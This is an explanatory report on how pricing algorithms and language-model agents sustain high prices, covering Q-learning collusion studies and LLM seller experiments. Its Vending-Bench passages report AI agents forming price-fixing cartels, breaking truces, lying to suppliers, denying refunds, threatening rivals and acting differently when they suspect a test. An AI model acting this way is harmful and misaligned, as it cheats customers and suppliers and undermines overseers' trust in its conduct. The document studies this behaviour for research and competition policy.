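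Chupilkin's game has much less of a story, but the options were still "attack" and "do nothing", and the prompt listed a successful attack as the best outcome. The main results held when he left out any one of the four models. He did not test other wordings, arguing that there is no natural set of all possible prompts to sample from. That is a fair reason not to expect identical numbers from every prompt, but it would still be informative to test neutral names for the options and a clear statement of whether payoffs add up.

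Payne cites an earlier study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflict scenarios. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, which suggests that the scenario alone did not cause the escalation. However, the models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

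## Learning algorithms that set prices and bids

Sellers can threaten each other without sending a message, because each can answer a price cut with a deeper one. If both expect this, neither cuts, and an observer sees only stable, high prices. That stability may depend on a threat that neither seller has to carry out, so pricing is relevant to aggression even when no price war occurs.

A price war counts as aggression only if a seller sets its price below its own best response, giving up profit to hurt its rival and stop the rival from undercutting.

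### When a high price can last

In the earlier example of price competition, each of two firms sells 80 units, minus 3 for every dollar of its own markup and plus 2 for every dollar of its rival's. When they compete in a single round, each sets a markup of $20 and earns $1,200. If both set a markup of $40, each would earn $1,600, the most they can earn together. But a firm that expects its rival to set a $40 markup does best with a markup of about $26.67, which earns it $2,133 and leaves the rival with $533.

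Suppose both firms charge $40 until one undercuts, after which both charge $20 for good. Four quantities determine whether undercutting pays:

- πC is a firm's profit per round while both keep the price high.
- πD is its profit in the round when it undercuts.
- πN is its profit per round in ordinary competition.
- δ, the discount factor, is the weight it gives to profit one round later.

Keeping the price high is worth πC/(1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth πD + δπN/(1 − δ). The high price can last if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

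*δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πN)*

Here the threshold is 533/933, or 57%. A more modest price is easier to sustain.

| Shared markup | Profit from keeping it (πC) | Profit from undercutting (πD) | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $1,375 | $1,408 | 16% |
| $30 | $1,500 | $1,633 | 31% |
| $40 | $1,600 | $2,133 | 57% |

A firm that discounts profits by 5% a year and changes its price monthly has a discount factor (δ) of 99.6%, if it is sure to meet the same rival again. Faster price changes raise δ further. They also let a rival retaliate before the firm that undercut it has earned much, whereas in trading races the fastest trader wins the prize.

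The punishment can also be short. With a δ of 95%, undercutting the $40 markup gains $533 at once, but each round of the price war that follows loses $400, so two rounds are enough to wipe out the gain.

If the condition holds, sellers can sustain a high price, but they won't necessarily reach it, because charging $20 forever is also an equilibrium for any δ.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

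Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would find such an arrangement without instructions or messages. Two sellers offered similar products that cost 1 unit to make, and customers could buy either or neither. If a seller charges p and its rival charges r, its share of customers is:

*e^((2 − p)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − r)/0.25) + 1]*

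The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, which earns each seller 0.223 per round. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.92 and earns each 0.337. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price can earn 0.412 for one round. The threshold for δ is therefore about 40%, and Calvano and colleagues set δ at 95%.

The programs used Q-learning, as did the players that learned to tag rivals in the apple-gathering game. Here the actions were prices and the reward was profit, so each program estimated the total future profit from charging each price in each situation, or state.

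A threat can affect these estimates even if no program represents it as a threat. In the two-firm example, keeping the $40 markup forever is worth $32,000 with a δ of 95%. If the rival answers a cut with two rounds of price war, a single cut is worth about $31,800. Suppose a program's estimate for cutting starts at $33,000 and α, the speed of learning, is 0.15. After 11 cuts, that estimate falls below $32,000, and keeping the price high then has the higher estimate. This assumes that the rival always responds the same way, but in practice it is learning too.

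In the experiment, a state consisted of both sellers' prices in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 states and 3,375 estimates per program. To explore, each program charged a random price with probability e^(−βt) in round t. In the main version, β was 0.000004, so this probability was 67% after 100,000 rounds and under 2% after a million. A session ended when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds.

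Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

*Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)*

Δ is 0% if sellers earn no more than in ordinary competition and 100% if they earn as much as a monopoly would. It averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions of the main version, and between 70% and 90% for other values of α and β. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

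Two controls suggest that the high prices depended on the threat of retaliation. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not retaliate, they earned little more than in ordinary competition. When the discount factor δ was only 35%, the profit gain was 16%, and most of that could come from the limited choice of prices.

#### A forced price cut

To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled and then forced one of them to undercut for a single round. Its rival cut its price in the next round, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. For example, a rival charging 1.78 dropped its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

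When the researchers forced a small price cut, both programs then set prices below the imposed one. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as a punishment but would be hard to explain if the market were mechanically returning to stable prices.

The programs never learned to punish price cuts permanently. Doing so would have worked badly during training, because one random price cut would have started an endless price war.

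### Taking turns

Sellers in real markets rarely change their prices at the same moment. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2018, later revised), Klein had two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices, so each price stood for two rounds. Each program chose its price based only on its rival's current price. The products were identical, and all customers chose the cheaper one.

With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive level, and 241 of those reached the monopoly profit. When Klein forced one program to cut its price in these 241 runs, the two programs undercut each other for several rounds until one jumped back to the monopoly price. The program that Klein had forced to cut its price lost money overall.

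With 25 possible prices, the programs almost never reached an equilibrium. They fell into cycles in which they undercut each other in small steps until one program raised its price sharply and the undercutting began again. The same program always raised the price, and it usually earned less than its rival. Average profits still stayed above the competitive level, so customers can pay more than they would under ordinary competition even when a market looks like a constant price war.

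### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied its effect on margins in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in a station's pricing, such as in how often it changed its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software spread.

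Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers relied on adoption decisions at brand headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues estimated that adoption raised margins by 9% at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, the result depended on whether both adopted.

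| Stations using the software | Change in local margins |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | +28% |

Stations without local competitors did not gain from adopting the software. This is evidence against the simplest innocent explanation, that the software just predicts demand better, because a monopolist would benefit from better predictions too. A later version of the study, which Harrington (2024) quotes, extends the pattern to markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted the software.

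According to Klein, the increase appeared gradually, as it might if programs were learning to keep prices high. But the researchers could not examine the software or tell whether it retaliated against price cuts. Harrington notes that one company, a2i Systems, supplied software to many German stations. If rivals shared a supplier, their prices could have moved together for reasons other than independent programs learning to cooperate.

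### Learning to bid

Buyers, like sellers, can gain from restraint, in their case by keeping prices low. Suppose two agents bid for an hour of computing time that each values at $10. They bid in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, and a coin toss decides ties. If both bid $2, each gains $4 on average. If one bids $2.10 instead, it wins and gains $7.90. In ordinary competition, both bid almost $10 and gain almost nothing. By the condition above, low bids can last if δ is at least about 50%.

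Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2022) simulated auctions between Q-learning bidders in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*. The programs settled on bids below the item's value in first-price auctions without extra feedback, but not in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the difference to the margin by which a bidder has reason to outbid its rival. In a first-price auction, the best response to a $2 bid is $2.10, since anything higher wastes money. After a period of random bids, the programs can therefore return to low bids that are close together. In a second-price auction, an agent facing a $2 bid pays $2 whether it bids $2.10 or $10. The higher bid can also still win if the rival raises its own, so bids climb towards $10.

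A deliberate cartel might find a second-price auction easier to exploit than a first-price auction. If one agent bids $10 and the other bids nothing, the first pays nothing, and the second cannot gain by outbidding it. The two could take turns winning this way. The result for Q-learning bidders therefore depends on how they learn, and it may not hold for agents that can agree to take turns.

Telling bidding programs the lowest bid that would have won made first-price auctions more competitive. With this information, a program can work out what a different bid would have earned without trying it. This suggests that the programs had bid low at least partly because of what they had failed to learn, and the same may be true of programs that set high prices.

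### Do the programs really punish?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in Calvano and colleagues' market. They measured prices instead of profits. On a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price), the pairs averaged 0.67. When one program was forced to cut its price, the response also matched the original study. The rival's price fell in 99% of pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%.

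The researchers then stopped all learning and tested the programs in other situations. When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its own price in 94% of pairs, much as it did after an undercut. This makes the price cuts look less like a defence against undercutting, although a seller could in theory punish any departure from the agreed price.

In 89% of pairs, prices eventually returned to the same level or cycle from all 225 states. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs could restart cooperation after any disruption. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso disagree, arguing that if prices return from every state, their return after a price cut is not evidence that the programs have a strategy for responding to price cuts. When programs had random estimates, prices also returned 70% of the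 time, although they took 14 rounds on average instead of five.

The programs were also poor at responding to a real threat. In one test, they faced a scripted seller that kept its price high until a program undercut it, then charged the competitive price permanently. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The programs had therefore not learned a general strategy for keeping prices high that would work against a new rival. In the 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues let re-paired programs keep learning, and cooperation partly recovered, but only after tens of thousands more rounds.

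#### A cut that would have paid

A forced cut lasts one round, and then the program goes back to its old behaviour. A seller could instead keep its price low. In the two-firm example, suppose one firm lowers its markup from $40 to $30 and keeps it there, and its rival settles at $35. The first firm then earns $1,800 per round instead of $1,600, even if a brief cut would have led to a costly price war.

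Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best such plan for each program against its partner's fixed strategy. It raised profits by 17.5% on average. They conclude that high prices lasted because the programs never tried these more profitable plans, not because a threat made undercutting unprofitable.

The two studies disagree on how often both programs best respond to each other. Calvano and colleagues found that both did so, at the prices they reached, in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in only one of 1,024 pairs. They think the original check covered only one-step changes, but Calvano and colleagues say they compared each program's strategy with the optimal strategy against its rival.

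Differences in training could explain part of the gap. Most of the newer programs trained for a fixed 2 million rounds, with the market reset every 10,000. In five pairs trained under the original stopping rule, the best plan still raised profits by an average of 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to tell how often the original programs could have undercut profitably.

The evidence supports a limited form of deterrence. A program that tries a brief price cut usually loses money, which may discourage it from cutting again while it is still learning. A more capable rival could probably undercut these programs at a profit.

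### How much exploration matters

If prices stay high because programs haven't tried enough alternatives, more exploration should lower them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2025 survey, describes research in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough showed no collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a related pattern when they gave programs more prices to choose from but no extra training. The index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200.

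Q-learning is also too slow for most markets. If prices changed once an hour, a million rounds would take 114 years. *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm, and the 2025 survey found little evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices.

Faster methods may not share this limitation. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more advanced algorithms learned high prices much sooner in the same kind of market. In some but not all runs, each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's, so neither could gain by undercutting. Poor learning cannot explain the high prices in those runs.

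### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Prices can also rise when sellers use the wrong model of demand. Many firms fit a curve to their own past prices and sales, leaving out what their competitors charge, and choose the price that maximises predicted profit. Such a seller cannot retaliate against a competitor's price cut because it doesn't observe competitors' prices.

In the two-firm example, raising a markup by $1 loses 3 sales if the rival's markup stays the same, but only 1 sale if the rival also raises its markup by $1. A firm that sees only its own data will conclude that higher prices lose few sales, and will charge too much. The table shows the markups two such firms would settle on, depending on how closely their past markups moved together.

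| Correlation between markups | Apparent sales lost per extra $1 | Final markup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | $20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $26.67 |
| 1 | 1 | $40 |

With perfectly correlated markups, both firms charge the monopoly price, although neither is trying to cooperate.

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) showed in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* how this correlation can arise on its own. Their sellers start by independently charging random prices. Each then repeatedly refits its demand curve and charges the price that looks best. If the sellers' average starting prices are similar and lie on the same side of the competitive price, they all then move their prices in the same direction. The resulting correlation makes customers seem less sensitive to price than they are.

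With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible combinations of starting averages lead to high prices. If all sellers start with very little variation around the same average, and that average is below the competitive price, they end up at the monopoly price. Baek and colleagues also found high prices in simulations with more realistic products and demand, based on the rental market in Greater Boston.

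Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, found that prices converge to the competitive level if each seller keeps making small, independent random price changes that don't shrink over time. This holds even when every seller ignores its rivals, because the random changes break the link between their prices. If the changes do shrink, prices can settle almost anywhere between competition and monopoly. Baek and colleagues' less reassuring result is compatible with these findings because their sellers experiment only at the start.

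Wu and Zeevi also found that sellers that track their rivals' prices earn more than those that don't, and that prices become competitive once such sellers are present. Firms might therefore stop using the flawed method over time, if they can tell that it is costing them money. They may not notice in a market where every firm uses it, because their profits may look healthy.

The petrol study found that margins rose only where both stations used pricing programs. A threat between the programs could produce this pattern, but so could two programs that each misjudge demand, and the study's results don't distinguish the two explanations.

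### A price strategy that never responds

High prices can survive even when one seller uses a good learning algorithm. In hindsight, a seller using a "no-swap-regret" algorithm could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. If all sellers use such algorithms, prices become competitive. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where a second seller instead draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution, whatever its rival does.

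Suppose two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to make, and a customer who will pay up to $10 buys from the cheaper one. Ordinary competition would push the price towards zero. Now suppose one seller follows a fixed strategy, charging $10 in 37% of rounds and otherwise picking a price between $3.68 and $10. It can set the probabilities of those lower prices so that the other seller, which uses a learning algorithm, does best by always charging just under $10.

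The learner then makes a sale only in the 37% of rounds when the fixed seller charges $10, and averages about $3.68 per round. The fixed seller undercuts it in the other rounds and also averages about $3.68. The customer pays $7.36 on average.

Neither seller can gain by changing its algorithm alone. The learner is already making the best response to a rival that never reacts, and the fixed seller has chosen the most profitable price distribution to use against a learner. There is no threat, because the fixed seller ignores everything the learner does. The fixed seller undercuts to make sales, not to punish the learner.

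Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues that collusion is "a two-way thing" and that a single seller must be able to refuse to take part. Aaron Roth, one of Collina's co-authors, says the fixed strategy could come from a seller that is "kind of dumb". *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that recent work distinguishes high algorithmic prices from collusion, the narrower case in which several firms' behaviour jointly sustains those high prices.

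The customer pays the same whatever keeps prices high, but the cause affects the risk to a seller that wants to cut its price. If a threat of retaliation keeps prices high, the cut may start a price war. If rivals have misjudged demand or never respond to competitors, the seller may be able to undercut them without retaliation.

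## Language models as competing sellers

Q-learning programs can need a million rounds before their prices settle, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about competitors, margins and price wars before it sets its first price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners and ran it for 300 rounds. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit and had a record of recent rounds and its own short notes. The two agents could not communicate.

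Lee (2026) reports in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that language models acting as competing sellers push prices above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds. Seemingly harmless prompt wording affected how far prices rose. Agents reminded that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume charged less than agents without the reminder, but still more than the competitive price.

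Fish and colleagues also analysed the agents' written plans and identified concern about price wars as one reason for the high prices. A Q-learner has to experience retaliation before the threat of it can affect its prices, whereas a language model may avoid cutting prices from the start because it predicts retaliation. But a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its price, so the plans are only weak evidence of the cause.

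### Agreements through a private channel

Anthropic placed three to eight selling agents in a pricing game, gave them all the same wholesale price, and had each maximise its own profit. In one version, the agents could talk on a private channel. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

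Dividing up a market can raise profits as much as fixing prices, and sellers can do it without communicating privately. In an experiment that Lee describes, Lin and colleagues (2024) had two language models each sell two products. Without exchanging messages, each model stopped selling the product its rival could make more cheaply. This lowers production costs but leaves customers with one seller for each product.

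In the version without direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny, but this does not prove collusion. If products are identical and customers buy the cheapest, ordinary competition also leads all sellers to the same price, just above wholesale. Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were, or whether agents with a private channel kept to their agreed minimums. The messages are therefore clearer evidence of collusion than the matched prices.

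### Markets that mix models from different companies

Lee tested whether high prices depend on all the sellers using the same model. Four sellers competed in a larger version of Calvano and colleagues' market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. High prices are harder to sustain with four sellers than with two. If three charge the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50, which cuts each rival's profit to 0.08. In the theory of repeated games, the monopoly price can last only if sellers value profit in the next round at least 56% as much as profit in the current one, compared with 40% for two sellers.

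Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Their reasoning was switched off or set to the minimum. Lee prompted the models to maximize long-run profit and did not mention undercutting or coordination. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 rounds each, and measured the last 50 rounds. The profit gain again runs from 0% (competitive profit) to 100% (monopoly profit).

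| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
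| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| 1 of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

A low profit gain does not always mean low prices. Prices can also be so high that they hurt the sellers as well as the customers, which isn't collusion even if the sellers call it cooperation. GPT sellers kept moving their prices towards their rivals' last prices, and in 14 of 20 runs the whole market drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where most customers buy nothing. Four of the all-Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, the price that every Gemini seller chose in the first round. Each seller then earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

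Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee notes a similar result from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who found that in a market where sellers chose quantities, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

Which models were mixed mattered more. Gemini and Claude together came close to the monopoly profit, while half of the four-way markets, with one of each model, ended near the competitive level. With only 20 runs per combination, many of the differences between mixed markets and their single-model counterparts could be due to chance. The low result for the four-way mixture is more reliable because it was nearly the same in two separate batches of runs.

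GPT sellers also made prices less stable. Prices settled in 11 of 100 runs that included them and in 102 of 120 runs that did not. One erratic model could therefore unsettle prices for every seller in a market, though customers would not necessarily pay less.

### Who profits from a high price

Gemini, which Lee describes as the price leader, led mainly by starting high. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. They lowered their prices over the first 30 rounds and barely changed them after that. Gemini settled at a higher price than the others, so markets with Gemini sellers tended to end up with higher prices.

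The models paired with Gemini gained most from this. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged an average of 1.85 and had a profit gain of 59%. The DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had a profit gain of 87%, compared with 24% when all four sellers were DeepSeek. Across the six two-model mixtures, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order when all four models competed, except that Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek, at 16% against 12%.

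A few cents' difference in price lasted because Gemini and Claude rarely retaliated once prices had settled. When a rival newly undercut them after round 30, Gemini sellers cut their prices in the next round 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18% of the time. In the first 30 rounds, both did so about half the time. Lee did not force any seller to make a deep cut, which might have provoked a stronger response.

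The sellers' notes also complicate the idea that fear of price wars keeps prices high. DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53% of rounds, Gemini's in 26% and Claude's in 4%. Yet all-Claude markets had the highest profit gain of the four single-model markets, and DeepSeek's sellers spent many rounds undercutting each other. A model may mention price wars because it is trying to avoid one or because it is already in one.

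### How a firm sets up its model

Prices also depend on what a model sees and how often it decides. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets with identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs eventually charge close to cost in these markets, but those that learn only from their own profits need between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to do so.

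Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model:

- **A price every round.** The model saw a full record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices, and named one price. Two sellers of this kind could keep prices high.
- **A plan every 25 rounds.** The model saw a summary of its own profits and assigned a probability to each possible price. A program then drew the prices for the next 25 rounds. Two sellers of this kind moved towards the competitive price.

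A model that sees its rival's prices can notice that both sellers are charging a high price and keep its own price there, whereas a model that sees only a summary of its own profits learns that high prices have sold little and shifts towards lower ones. The second method also costs the firm much less, because the firm uses the model less often. But the two methods differ in several ways, so comparing them does not show which difference matters most.

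In some mixed markets, a seller that chose its price every round set it high, and a rival that could not see that price learned to charge slightly less. The first seller then occasionally cut its price to win customers before raising it to the high level again. Both sellers' prices stayed above cost. Unlike the Gemini sellers in Lee's markets, the first seller won back some of the sales it had lost.

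The language models also earned more than many standard programs by repeatedly undercutting them while those programs were still learning. This is ordinary competition, and it benefits customers. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that use the rival's price to calculate what every other price they could have charged would have earned.

Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but they warn competition authorities that checking a seller's prompt and model is not enough. A model that prices competitively under one set-up may keep prices high under another.

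### Vending machines in competition

The sellers in these experiments could do little except choose prices. Agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the start-up Andon Labs, can also mislead suppliers, strike deals with rivals and refuse refunds. Arena is a competitive version of a test described in the company's *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices, and its score is its final bank balance. In Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but each gets its own score.

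In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel and recruited all three of its rivals, according to Claude World. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.6's successor, Opus 4.7, in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds.

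Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models. In one case, it agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Andon Labs found no cases of it lying about refunds or using control over supplies to dictate a rival's prices, as earlier models had done. It also did worse at business, setting high prices for Coke and refusing to lower them even when sales stopped.

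The table shows the three rounds of games that followed.

| Month | Competitors | Games | Price-fixing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did | Fable 5 came last |
| July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every game | Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 $7,000, Kimi K3 $3,200 |
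| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 |

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. But messages about coordination also made up more than twice as large a share of its emails.

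The July balances come from TechFeed, which also reports that the agents knew their rivals were AIs but saw them only under human pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead lists Opus 5 with the highest balance, $11,182, but that figure is its average when it ran a machine without competitors.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces in these games, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed minimum prices and a division of products.

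In September, Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, did not collude in any of its four games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time. Opus 5 had colluded in all six of its games. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a split this complete would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. However, the rivals also changed, and collusion requires a willing partner, so the difference may not be due to Opus 5.5 alone. The thirty rejections are better evidence about Opus 5.5 itself, because they show that it noticed the option and turned it down. Four games is still a small sample. A model that colluded in a third of its games would have a one-in-five chance of not colluding in any of four.

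### Undercutting, broken promises and threats

A vending agent that breaks a price-fixing agreement deceives its rivals but may help customers. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a case from July in which three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose nine customers a day each buy one drink from the cheapest machine, and split evenly between machines if prices are the same. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells three drinks and earns $1.95. An agent that charges $2.14 sells all nine and earns $5.76, while the others earn nothing. That price cut alone saves each customer only a cent. If the rivals respond and all three prices fall to $1.60, each customer saves 55 cents and each agent earns 30 cents a day.

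Proposing a minimum price with the intention of breaking it is aggression, because the proposal benefits the agent only if rivals are left with overpriced drinks. Undercutting alone is not aggression, and the count of 11 broken truces does not distinguish between the two, since an agent may also abandon an agreement it had meant to keep. The count is also a poor measure of harm to customers, who would usually have been worse off if Opus 5 had kept its promises.

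Threats can hurt customers by preventing price cuts. Opus 4.8 frequently threatened price wars against agents that charged less than the agreed price. It threatened one rival with a war of attrition, saying that it and another agent had much deeper reserves and that the rival "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom".

Fable 5 planned to gain more lasting control over a rival by becoming its wholesale supplier, which would make the rival dependent and let Fable 5 dictate its prices. A wholesale deal can benefit both sides, but using one to control a competitor's prices weakens the competitor and harms customers.

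Rivalry cannot explain all of the misconduct. In a run with no competing agents, Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda, then told another that its current supplier charged $1.00, a price it had requested but not received. The second supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

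The other two models in the September games also deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A model that refuses to join cartels may therefore still be dishonest. Customers also lost money. Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across its six games in July, according to TechRepublic.

Agents could succeed without misconduct, as GPT-5.5 did when it won in April. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games without colluding, though it lied to suppliers. Fable 5 started every cartel in its games and came last. An agent that organises a cartel raises its rivals' profits too, much as Gemini's high prices benefited DeepSeek in Lee's markets.

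### Pressures in the simulation

The basic prompt tells agents that they "will be judged solely on your bank account balance". This encourages them to ignore everyone else's interests but doesn't tell them to form cartels. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 also competed for money but did not collude, so the goal alone cannot explain the cartels. A business might well give its agent a similar goal, although it would normally also expect the agent to obey the law.

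In at least one version of the Arena, Claude Mythos Preview's prompt included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety tests. An agent that pursues only profit gains nothing from a rival's loss unless it wins the rival's customers. If only the most profitable agents survive, any loss to a rival helps. Such a threat therefore makes sabotage and betrayal more attractive, while a cartel that raises everyone's profits equally does not improve any agent's rank.

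Weak supervision may also have mattered. Agents had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, but Opus 4.8 reasoned that the rules did not flag price coordination as unfair. TechRepublic warns that an agent with a hard business target and a weak way to escalate problems may learn that complaints change nothing. A real cartel would risk fines and lawsuits, and real customers could complain to someone outside the company. Games without these risks probably overstate how profitable collusion would be, but they may be a fair test of how an unsupervised agent behaves.

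The models often recognised that they were in a simulation, and this could make their behaviour worse or better. Opus 4.8 justified one agreement by saying that the simulation allowed price coordination. In another case, it declined to collude because that was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks it feared a programmed punishment. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered it under the name "market stabilization". In a real shop, a model might behave better if it had colluded because it thought no real person would suffer, or worse if it had refused because it expected a test.

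Newer models may recognise the test more easily. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, covers Claude Fable 5.2's year of running a vending machine. The model recalled details from the benchmark's research paper and suspected that supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints were part of the test. It placed only small orders, missed wholesale discounts and ranked twelfth. Its suspicions were partly correct, because the benchmark's published description mentions dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and refund demands.

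Andon Labs has since started *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents come up with their own ideas for real businesses and compete to make the most profit. Their customers are real, so a model has less reason to dismiss any harm as imaginary. The early businesses were small and sold different things, so they had little to collude over. One of them, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177.

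## Rules, training and communication that change the outcome

The vending agents could fix prices because nobody fined them, and the job-queue agents could send millions of requests because requests were free. The owner of a marketplace or server can change the rules to remove such incentives. A developer can instead change how its model responds to them.

### Charges, quotas and queues

Suppose ten agents want a slot on a server, worth 100 units to each, and the system picks the winner at random from all the requests. If each agent sends one request, each has a 10% chance. Sending a second request raises an agent's chance to 18%, an increase worth about 8 units. Every agent therefore has a reason to send more, even though nobody gains if they all do.

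If the first request is free and each further one costs 9 units, an agent that sends a second request loses about 1 unit by doing so, so each agent sends one and pays nothing. The charge has to be close to the gain from sending another request. At 0.01 units per request, the Tullock formula implies that each agent would send about 900.
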